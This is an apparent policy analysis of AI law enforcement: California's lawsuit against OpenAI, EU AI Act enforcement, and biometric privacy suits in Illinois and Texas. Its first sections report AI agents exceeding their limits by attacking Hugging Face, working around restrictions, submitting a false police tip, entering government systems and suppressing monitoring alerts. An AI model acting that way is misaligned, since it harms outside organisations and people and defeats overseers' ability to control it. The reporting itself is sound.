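The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials stop conduct that endangers a whole community, such as polluting its water. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that California's bans on harmful and deceptive conduct are not new, though OpenAI's technology may be.

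The wording of SB 53 is one likely reason for leaving it out. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the category for models that deceive their developer could plausibly apply, and the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

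This explanation is incomplete, because California also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. That allegation closely resembles an SB 53 claim, since a developer can breach SB 53 by failing to follow its framework even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

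The older laws also offer better remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas under the older laws Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, surrender its profits from the risky practices, and end the alleged nuisance. The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

That penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counts 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If it counts 17,600 hostile actions, they would owe $88 million. Counting misleading statements could also produce a large sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting each deceptive communication about pelvic implants as a separate violation.

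The nuisance claim may be difficult to win. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company did not endanger the whole community. The state responds that power grids, hospitals and banks could be next (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). That response will be more persuasive if the state can prove more incidents.

SB 53's precise definition of incidents limits officials' discretion, but it also excluded the most prominent AI accident of the law's first year. The Unfair Competition Law is broad enough to cover the attack, but it leaves Bonta much freer to choose whom to sue. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would apply to every large developer,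 while a court order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to continue the same practices.

### OpenAI's reply and the Anthropic comparison

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports on the problem and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

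The underlying problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face announcement, according to Constantin. Johnson notes that testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

Anthropic is the best available comparison. On 9 October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who treated it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026),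 the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known incident | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for over two days | One model sent police a false tip |
| Discovery | Hugging Face detected the attack | Company found it about two months later |
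| Disclosure | Announced the attack in July, but had published 27 of more than 80 incidents by November | Disclosed breakouts in the summer and published a report in October |
| Promises | State alleges that it misled the public about its safeguards | No such allegation by California |
| Response in California | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit | Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" |

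On these facts, the attack on Hugging Face was more serious than the false tip sent through a public form. It involved far more agents and a sustained effort to break into another company, although Cheng (2026) wrote in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that it did no serious damage. The definition OpenAI proposed for SB 53 would clearly cover the attack, but probably not the false tip.

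Australia provides a similar contrast, though the evidence comes partly from the companies' own accounts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI had apologised there and named four government agencies whose systems its models had accessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

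The comparison has a serious weakness because California learned of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI by investigating the company, but has announced no subpoena to Anthropic, Google or Meta. Nobody outside those companies knows what a similar investigation would find. The assessment that the impact was minimal comes from Anthropic itself. Reports in late October that Claude had got past a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia suggest that the public record is still growing.

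OpenAI's openness may have made the company easier to sue. Bonta's lawyers cite its report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. New York City had a similar problem when it checked only employers that had already published bias audits. If companies that publish their failures are sued and those that hide them are not, other developers will publish less. California would reply that OpenAI also withheld a great deal, and that its refusal to answer the subpoena is itself a legitimate reason to sue.

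Four non-profit groups sued more companies than California did. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before California's suit, they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems the companies cannot control. The groups use the same competition law as the state and want a court order rather than money. Their suit shows that California could have sued the whole industry. But it relies heavily on the general danger of frontier AI, whereas California's case involves a specific attack, specific promises and a disputed subpoena. A prosecutor can reasonably bring a strong case before several uncertain ones.

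OpenAI would struggle to meet the legal test for selective prosecution, which requires evidence that the prosecutor had an unjustifiable motive and that a similar offender was not prosecuted. Its public complaint of selective enforcement will become more convincing if California learns of a comparable attack by another developer's agents and does nothing. Bonta could answer this complaint well by sending all the large developers the same questions.

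### Bonta's incentives and earlier dealings with OpenAI

Limited staff could explain why California started with one company. The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta, and in October the same office was also challenging federal rules on fuel economy and power plants, according to Headwaters Wire. Bonta has called AI a top priority that needs "all hands on deck", but each case against a frontier developer involves a rich defendant and complicated technical evidence.

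California elects its attorney general, and suing a famous technology company can help a politician's career. Bonta was seeking re-election on 3 November. The suit came 13 days later, too late to win him votes in that election, although the investigation made news during the campaign. Party loyalty explains little, because fifteen Republican attorneys general had threatened OpenAI over the same attack and at least eight states were already suing it over harm to ChatGPT users. Publicity is a more plausible influence, because voters know ChatGPT better than most rival products, but no public evidence shows that it affected Bonta's decision.

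Bonta also had an unusual relationship with OpenAI before the attack, because in 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared its corporate restructuring, under a binding agreement that required security commitments. One was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. A failure at OpenAI reflects badly on the agreement, so Bonta might prefer to overlook it, or he might sue to show that he had not been too trusting. The agreement also gives his office a reason to know more about OpenAI's safety arrangements than about its competitors'.

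In May 2026 a coalition of watchdog groups asked Bonta to investigate a possible conflict of interest. They said that several OpenAI executives held investments in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a large supply deal with OpenAI (Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026)). No inquiry into the deal appears to have become public. The Midas complaint, also from outsiders, had no visible result either, whereas an attack that made headlines around the world led to a lawsuit within months. This pattern is better explained by Bonta's office reacting to publicity and obvious harm than by a settled wish to protect or punish OpenAI.

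### Sorting the incident reports

Most future incidents will attract less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, so enforcement will depend heavily on how officials handle the confidential reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that how the state sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also advise the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

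How the Office of Emergency Services sorts the reports it receives matters for selective enforcement because only the attorney general can seek penalties. SB 53 allows the office to pass reports to other agencies but does not require it to. An official there could classify a favoured company's report as minor, in which case the attorney general's lawyers might never see it and few people would notice the favour.

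Personal connections could also influence the sorting, because the field is small. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and two other contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves are normal and bring officials expertise they badly need, but as a result the person who reads an incident report may know the people who wrote it.

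California could limit the risk of selective enforcement by publishing its criteria for sorting reports before it needs to apply them. For instance, it could send the attorney general every report of a model entering an outside computer system without permission, and require a written reason whenever the state takes no further action. Auditors could then compare how officials treated similar reports from different companies, even if the reports stayed confidential.

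## Enforcement of the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to penalise frontier developers under the AI Act, whereas in California one elected official makes that decision. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026 and has since sent questions to more than 30 companies, but no fine appears to have become public. The Act obliges national authorities to respond to accidents with high-risk AI systems, although the EU has postponed the rules on those systems until December 2027 or later. The Act leaves the Commission largely free to decide whether to intervene against a model. The Commission also negotiates tariffs with the United States, whose government objects to European penalties on American technology companies. So far there is little evidence that this has led the Commission to spare them.

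### Who enforces which rules

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks. An AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models (Article 88), and it does so through its AI Office. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents (Article 55). The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

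National market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products on sale, supervise most AI systems. But under the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, along with AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines (Article 75). ChatGPT, Claude and the version of Grok on X each fall into one of these two groups. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents complicate this division and could delay intervention.

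| Rules | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | Duties in August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
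| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures (Articles 99 and 101). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Putting the leading chatbots under the Commission avoids a weakness of European data protection law, which lets a company choose its regulator by opening an office in a particular country, such as Ireland. The drawback is that a company needs leniency from only one enforcer, whereas in the United States several states can act on the same breach.

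### The postponement

The original Act applied most rules on high-risk systems from August 2026, with an extra year for systems in regulated products. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause. In November, however, the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025).

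The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. Both were true, and companies can hardly follow standards that have not been written. But companies got 16 more months to comply partly because governments had missed their own deadline.

Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the national governments rejected this and set fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The fixed dates were a considerable improvement, because a company that wanted more time could otherwise have lobbied the Commission to delay its confirmation.

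The lobbying probably had some effect, but the companies got less than they asked for, and the EU did not postpone the rules on models. A delay for a whole industry resembles under-enforcement more than favouritism. For some products, the delay could last much longer than 16 months, because a system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly (Article 111). Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A company with a hiring tool that might not comply therefore has a reason to launch it by 1 December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

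### Where the Act leaves a choice

Enforcers' strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Under Article 73, a company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report.

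Authorities also have duties when no accident has occurred. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system (Article 79). If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct it within 15 working days at most, and must restrict or withdraw the system if the company fails. Officials still decide what counts as a sufficient reason or an appropriate measure, but an official who did nothing for a month after a fatal accident would clearly have broken the law.

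These duties will have little to apply to until December 2027, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

The Commission has no duty to act when a model causes an accident. Since August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But under Article 93 it "may" request safety measures or a recall where necessary and appropriate, and fines are also optional. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission has no deadline for responding. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model (Article 90), but the Commission may still decide to do nothing.

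The case for this freedom is that withdrawing a model could disable thousands of products that depend on it, and that a seven-day deadline might push officials into a bad decision. A duty to publish a reasoned response would avoid that problem, but the Act does not impose one.

For the chatbots and other systems it supervises, the AI Office has somewhat less freedom:

| Step | What the AI Office must do | What it may choose |
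|---|---|---|
| A national authority asks it to act | Answer within four months, with reasons if it declines | Whether to act |
| It suspects a breach | Nothing further | Whether to open an investigation |
| It finds a breach | Adopt a decision establishing the breach | Whether to impose a fine |
| The company offers commitments | Give reasons if it rejects them as inadequate | Whether to make them binding and end the case |
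| It finds no grounds for a decision against the company | Close the case by a decision | When to reach that conclusion |

The AI Office must publish the decisions that end its investigations, including those that clear a company (Article 75d). That makes it harder to drop a case quietly, though the AI Office could leave an investigation unfinished, since the Act sets no deadline. The easiest way to favour a company would be never to investigate it. If a national authority had asked for an investigation, the AI Office would have to give that authority a reason for not opening one, but would not have to publish it.

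### Staff and first requests

The AI Office began enforcing the Act with a small team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. The whole office had more than 125 in 2025, but several of its units promote AI rather than supervise it. Ireland's data protection regulator, which is notoriously slow, has 295. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which guarantees very little. But it lets the office recover the full cost of a case from a company that broke the rules on AI systems.

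Many national governments were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Naming a contact point is also easier than preparing to enforce the law, since an authority needs money and engineers before it can test anything.

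The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler wrote that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 developers, some about safety and some about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). A developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

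The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organisations that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Because the AI Office questioned both companies, OpenAI would find it harder to complain of being singled out in Europe than in California, which has sued only OpenAI and has not announced a subpoena to Anthropic. But the companies' answers are not public, and an official who wanted to help one of them could accept a poor answer.

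Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these break-ins. One difficulty is that it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market (Article 2), and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The answer may therefore depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market. The Commission declined to say which versions were available there (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

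Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In September, Regnier described the Act as "fully enforced", although its high-risk rules had not started, and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. No order against a developer appears to have become public by early December.

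### American pressure and the cases against X

In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules.

The main target of American criticism is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission enforces it against those platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 5 December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated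 with the law, from entering the country.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X is still challenging the fine in court. In September the US Justice Department applied to support that challenge, arguing that the Commission was trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction. Speaking for the Commission, Regnier said it enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". He did not expect the dispute to affect tariff talks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

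The EU fined X less than two weeks after Lutnick's offer, so it had not given in to the United States. The fine might still have been larger or come sooner without the threats.

The Commission's investigation of Grok is a harder test. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. The Commission opened a DSA case on 26 January 2026 and said that the risks "seem to have materialised" (quoted in Mann 2026, *EC probes Grok, X*). It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle 2026) put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and questions how well the Commission can enforce the law in more contested cases if it cannot do so against such clearly illegal material.

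After ten months, the Commission does not appear to have published provisional findings on Grok, which is a long time for the victims but not unusual for the Commission. In its first case against X, it took seven months to reach provisional findings and two years to impose the fine. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements, opened in April 2024, took more than two and a half years to reach provisional findings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced them on the day Vergnolle's article appeared. The delay over Grok is therefore poor evidence of favouritism. The findings against Meta, and those against TikTok the month before, also suggest that American pressure has not stopped the Commission from pursuing large platforms.

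Since 2 December 2026 the Omnibus has banned AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images, giving the AI Office a second way to act against Grok. The Parliament and national governments added this ban, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban does not cover the images made the previous winter.

The preamble to the Omnibus may also make the ban awkward to enforce. Under it, officials should begin with the platform's own DSA risk reports, and X's reports left out Grok. Officials may also use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The AI Office might therefore have to ask X for documents that the Commission already holds. The Irish data protection inquiry into Grok is separate from both laws.

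### What an injured person can do

Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the responsible authority (Article 85), and the AI Office has separate online tools for complainants and whistleblowers. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require it to decide each one. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act does not give complainants the right to have a national court review the authority's decision, though national law may. Anyone challenging the AI Office would have to go to the EU's own courts, which seldom let outsiders sue the Commission for failing to act.

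The Act also gives individuals no right to compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and prove that AI caused the harm. They can still sue under other laws, including national rules on negligence and privacy and the EU's new Product Liability Directive. For example, a woman whose photograph Grok had altered could sue over the misuse of her image without relying on the AI Act.

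Consumer associations have more scope to enforce the Act than individuals do. Article 110, which took effect in July 2026, lets them bring collective actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers. They can ask a court to stop the breach, and can seek compensation where other European or national law provides for it. A German federation used a similar national procedure to win up to €830 million from Volkswagen.

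The lack of a right to sue under the AI Act may not matter much to a person with a serious injury. It matters much more when a company skips a required risk assessment and nobody can show a loss. An applicant rejected by an untested hiring program may have no claim under any other law, and will get no compensation from a complaint even if the authority acts on it.

Many injured people will also depend on the AI Office for proof. A claimant who argues that Grok lacked reasonable safeguards needs records of how xAI tested it, which the office can demand and an individual often cannot. A published decision that xAI broke the law would be valuable evidence in court. But if the office accepts commitments from the company instead, it can close the case without deciding whether xAI broke the law, and the claimant will have to prove that alone.

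## Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas: who may sue

Illinois and Texas both require companies to get a person's consent before they scan a fingerprint or a face for commercial use. Illinois lets people sue a company that violates their rights, while Texas lets only the attorney general sue. People in Illinois have filed thousands of lawsuits, mostly against employers with fingerprint time clocks. Texas brought no case for almost 13 years and then won two very large settlements. Private lawyers are selective too, since they prefer defendants who can pay, but no official can stop them from suing. Most AI laws nevertheless leave enforcement to public officials, as Texas does.

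### Two laws on the same conduct

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that ran fingerprint payments in shops went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would buy their data. Texas's biometric privacy law took effect in April 2009. Both laws cover fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and records of hand or face geometry.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
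| Before collecting | Explain in writing what the company collects, why and for how long, and get written consent | Inform the person and get consent |
| Deletion | When the purpose ends, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company | Within a year after the purpose ends |
| Who can sue | Any person "aggrieved" by a violation | The attorney general |
| Sum per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or the actual loss if greater | Up to $25,000 |
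| Who receives it | The people who sue | The state |

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* provides for statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law for each breach and payable without proof of how much anyone lost. A successful claimant can also recover lawyers' fees. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* provides only for a civil penalty.

### Rosenbach and the surge in lawsuits

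Hardly anyone used the Illinois law at first, partly because it was unclear whether people could sue a company that had broken the rules but done them no further harm. The case that settled this began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip and the park scanned his thumb for a season pass. His mother said nobody had told the family about the scan beforehand or asked for written consent, but she did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print.

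In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let Stacy Rosenbach sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any injury beyond a violation of the act. A person cannot replace a fingerprint as they would a password, so the court thought it made little sense to make people wait to sue until someone had misused theirs. It also noted that private lawsuits were the act's only means of enforcement. Liability without proof of further injury would give companies "the strongest possible incentive to conform to the law", and the court expected compliance to cost them little.

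Lawyers responded to the ruling at once by filing class actions, which are single lawsuits on behalf of many people with similar claims. Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik (2019), who track class actions for a firm that defends employers, counted 151 new ones under the act in the 148 days after the ruling.

| Year | Class actions under the Illinois act |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2016 | 9 |
| 2017 | 69 |
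| 2018 | 79 |
| 2019 | Nearly 300 |
| 2020 and 2021 | More than 300 a year |
| 2022 | 362 |
| 2023 | 417 |
| 2024 | 427 |
| 2025 | 150 |

The figures up to 2019 come from the Institute for Legal Reform's *A Bad Match* (2021), a report by a business lobby, and the later ones from the law firm Duane Morris, as reported by Legal Newsline. Other counts differ but also show the sharp rise in 2019. The number of companies scanning fingerprints cannot have quadrupled that year, so most of the rise must reflect conduct that was already illegal but that nobody had pursued.

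The largest settlement under the act came from a 2015 suit over Facebook's "Tag Suggestions" feature, which measured the faces in users' photographs and proposed names for them. Facebook offered $550 million in January 2020, but the judge doubted that this was enough, and the company raised its offer to $650 million. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021. Nearly 1.6 million of the about 6.9 million class members filed claims, and each claimant was due at least $345. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

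### One employee and a thousand scans

The act sets a sum "for each violation", but until 2023 it was unclear whether an employer who scanned the same finger every day committed one violation or hundreds. Suppose an employer never asks for written consent, and an employee scans a finger four times a day, at the start and end of the shift and of lunch. Over 250 working days, that is 4 × 250 = 1,000 scans.

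| Method of counting | Negligent employer | Reckless employer |
|---|---|---|
| Per scan | 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 million | 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million |
| Per person | $1,000 | $5,000 |

With 50 such employees, a negligent employer would owe $50 million by one method and $50,000 by the other. Sending each scan to an outside company that runs the time clock can be a further violation, which could double these sums.

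In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that each unlawful scan of a fingerprint is a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had required staff to scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips and use computers. The majority reasoned that the system had to capture the print each time to compare it with the stored copy. The dissenting judges replied that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, because later scans give the company nothing it does not already have. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 current and former workers.

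The dissenters had the better account of the harm, since the thousandth scan is less harmful than the first. But the majority had a point that if only the first scan counted, an employer that hadn't obtained consent for it would have little reason to start asking.

The court tried to soften the result by saying judges could award less than the full amount and that nothing in the act suggested the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. This soon mattered to BNSF, a railway that had lost the first jury trial under the act, in a case about truck drivers' fingerprints. A federal judge vacated the $228 million award because damages were discretionary, according to Crowell's *Biggest Illinois decisions of 2023* (2023). BNSF later settled for $75 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker.

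In August 2024, Illinois's *Public Act 103-0769* limited a person to at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The act also allows consent by electronic signature.

A federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the new limit applies to cases already pending (Canter, *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA amendment applies retroactively*). One worker in that case had scanned a finger about 1,500 times and could have sought $7.5 million under the old method (Duane Morris, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). The court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, so state judges could still disagree (Hutchinson, *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*).

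### Clearview and a settlement paid in shares

Clearview AI built a face search engine from billions of photographs it had copied from the internet, and sold access mainly to police. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union brought a private suit against the company under the Illinois act, seeking a change in its conduct rather than money. Clearview settled in 2022, agreeing to stop offering the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States and to keep it from Illinois police for five years.

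The people in the photographs did less well in a separate class action. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered them the value of a 23% stake in the company, which the lawyers estimated at about $52 million. The judge approved the deal in March 2025, although 22 state attorneys general objected that it did not stop Clearview from using the photographs and might never pay anyone much. The deal also gave the victims a financial interest in Clearview's success. Bankruptcy might have left them with nothing, but the case shows how poorly damages work against a company whose main asset is the data it took.

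### A single enforcer in Texas

Texas first sued under its biometric law in February 2022. Attorney General Ken Paxton accused Meta, Facebook's parent, of breaking the law with Tag Suggestions, the feature that had led to the Illinois settlement. That October he sued Google over its photo app, voice assistant and home cameras. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, and in May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, though Google's payment also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing.

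Private claimants in Illinois and the state of Texas won settlements from Facebook that were similar relative to population, at about $51 and $48 per resident. But the Illinois claimants sued seven years earlier, while the feature was still running, and Texas sued after Facebook had announced that it would end the feature. Users who filed claims in Illinois received cheques, whereas the Texas money went to the state.

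Texas officials sued nobody under the law for over a decade. This is clear under-enforcement, but it does not prove that they were protecting Facebook. Several attorneys general in other states had no biometric laws of their own with which to set an example. Paxton has since pursued Meta again, winning a $1 billion settlement over child safety in August 2026 (Klibanoff (2026), in *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case*).

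Paxton's choice of targets has nevertheless attracted suspicion. He sued OpenAI in October 2026 while Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was funding his US Senate campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Other states had already sued OpenAI, so it was not an odd choice. Proving that the lawsuit was a favour to Musk would require evidence that Paxton ignored a similar breach by Musk's company or acted at Musk's request.

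When only one official can enforce a law, enforcement also depends on elections. By early December Paxton was dropping lawsuits as he prepared to leave office, and his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, planned to review the rest (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). A new attorney general should be free to drop a bad case, but if he drops a good one under Texas's biometric law, nobody else can bring it.

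A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue for the same penalty of up to $25,000, but current law gives them no such right. Since January 2026, Texas has also exempted the use of biometric data to train AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual, so even an independent enforcer could not pursue the exempted uses.

### Objections to private suits

Business groups complain most about suits over paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose legal arm published *A Bad Match*, objects that lawyers have sued companies of all sizes over highly technical provisions. A small employer may have bought a fingerprint time clock without knowing the law existed. Under *Cothron*, it could in theory have owed $6 million for scanning six employees a thousand times each. That was a strong objection to counting each scan as a separate violation. The objection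 is much weaker now that the same six people could recover $6,000 for a negligent violation, and the employer could have avoided the problem with a one-page form.

Critics also object to lawyers' fees. *Who benefits from BIPA*, a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that lawyers in eight consumer settlements received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case, compared with $506 per person. The comparison is misleading because one firm may represent a million people. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the fund. That is a large sum, but the class would have received nothing if no lawyer had taken the case. Texas also hired private firms to help it sue Meta.

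The payments fall well short of the damages set by the statute. Facebook's $650 million settlement was worth about $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the minimum for a single negligent violation, and claimants got more only because most people never filed. A settlement at that discount deters a company less than full statutory damages would. Still, it was far more than any regulator had made Facebook pay over face recognition by then.

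Some companies withheld products or features in Illinois instead of asking for consent. Sony did not sell its face-recognising robot dog there, Google's art app would not match users' selfies with paintings, and Meta switched off some of its camera effects. Consumers lost some harmless amusements. However, Google and Meta imposed the same restrictions in Texas, so Illinois residents' right to sue cannot be the whole explanation.

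### How private lawyers choose defendants

A lawyer who sues a rich company and ignores a poor one for the same breach is enforcing the law selectively too. A lawyer working for a third of the recovery would earn about $1.7 million if 5,000 employees were awarded $1,000 each, but only $2,000 if the employer had six employees. Lawyers also like suing over fingerprint clocks because the evidence is easy to find. The clock records who scanned a finger, and lawyers can check whether the employer has signed consent forms. Covert face recognition may be worse for privacy, but nobody can sue over it until someone discovers it.

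The drop in lawsuits after the 2024 amendment shows how much the money at stake affects whether lawyers sue. New class actions fell by 65% in 2025, and Duane Morris attributes this largely to lawyers moving to more lucrative statutes. The amendment did not cause all of the fall, according to lawyers quoted in Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025). Federal filings had already dropped before it passed, from more than two dozen in the first quarter of 2023 to 13 in the first quarter of 2024 (Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down*). Some employers had presumably started to comply, but few people would expect two-thirds of violations to have disappeared in a year.

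This bias differs from political favouritism in two ways. It tends to direct lawsuits at companies with many victims, which is roughly where an honest official would start. A company also cannot escape a suit by befriending one lawyer, because any other lawyer can take the case. Facebook's money and connections did not prevent the Illinois suit and probably made it more attractive.

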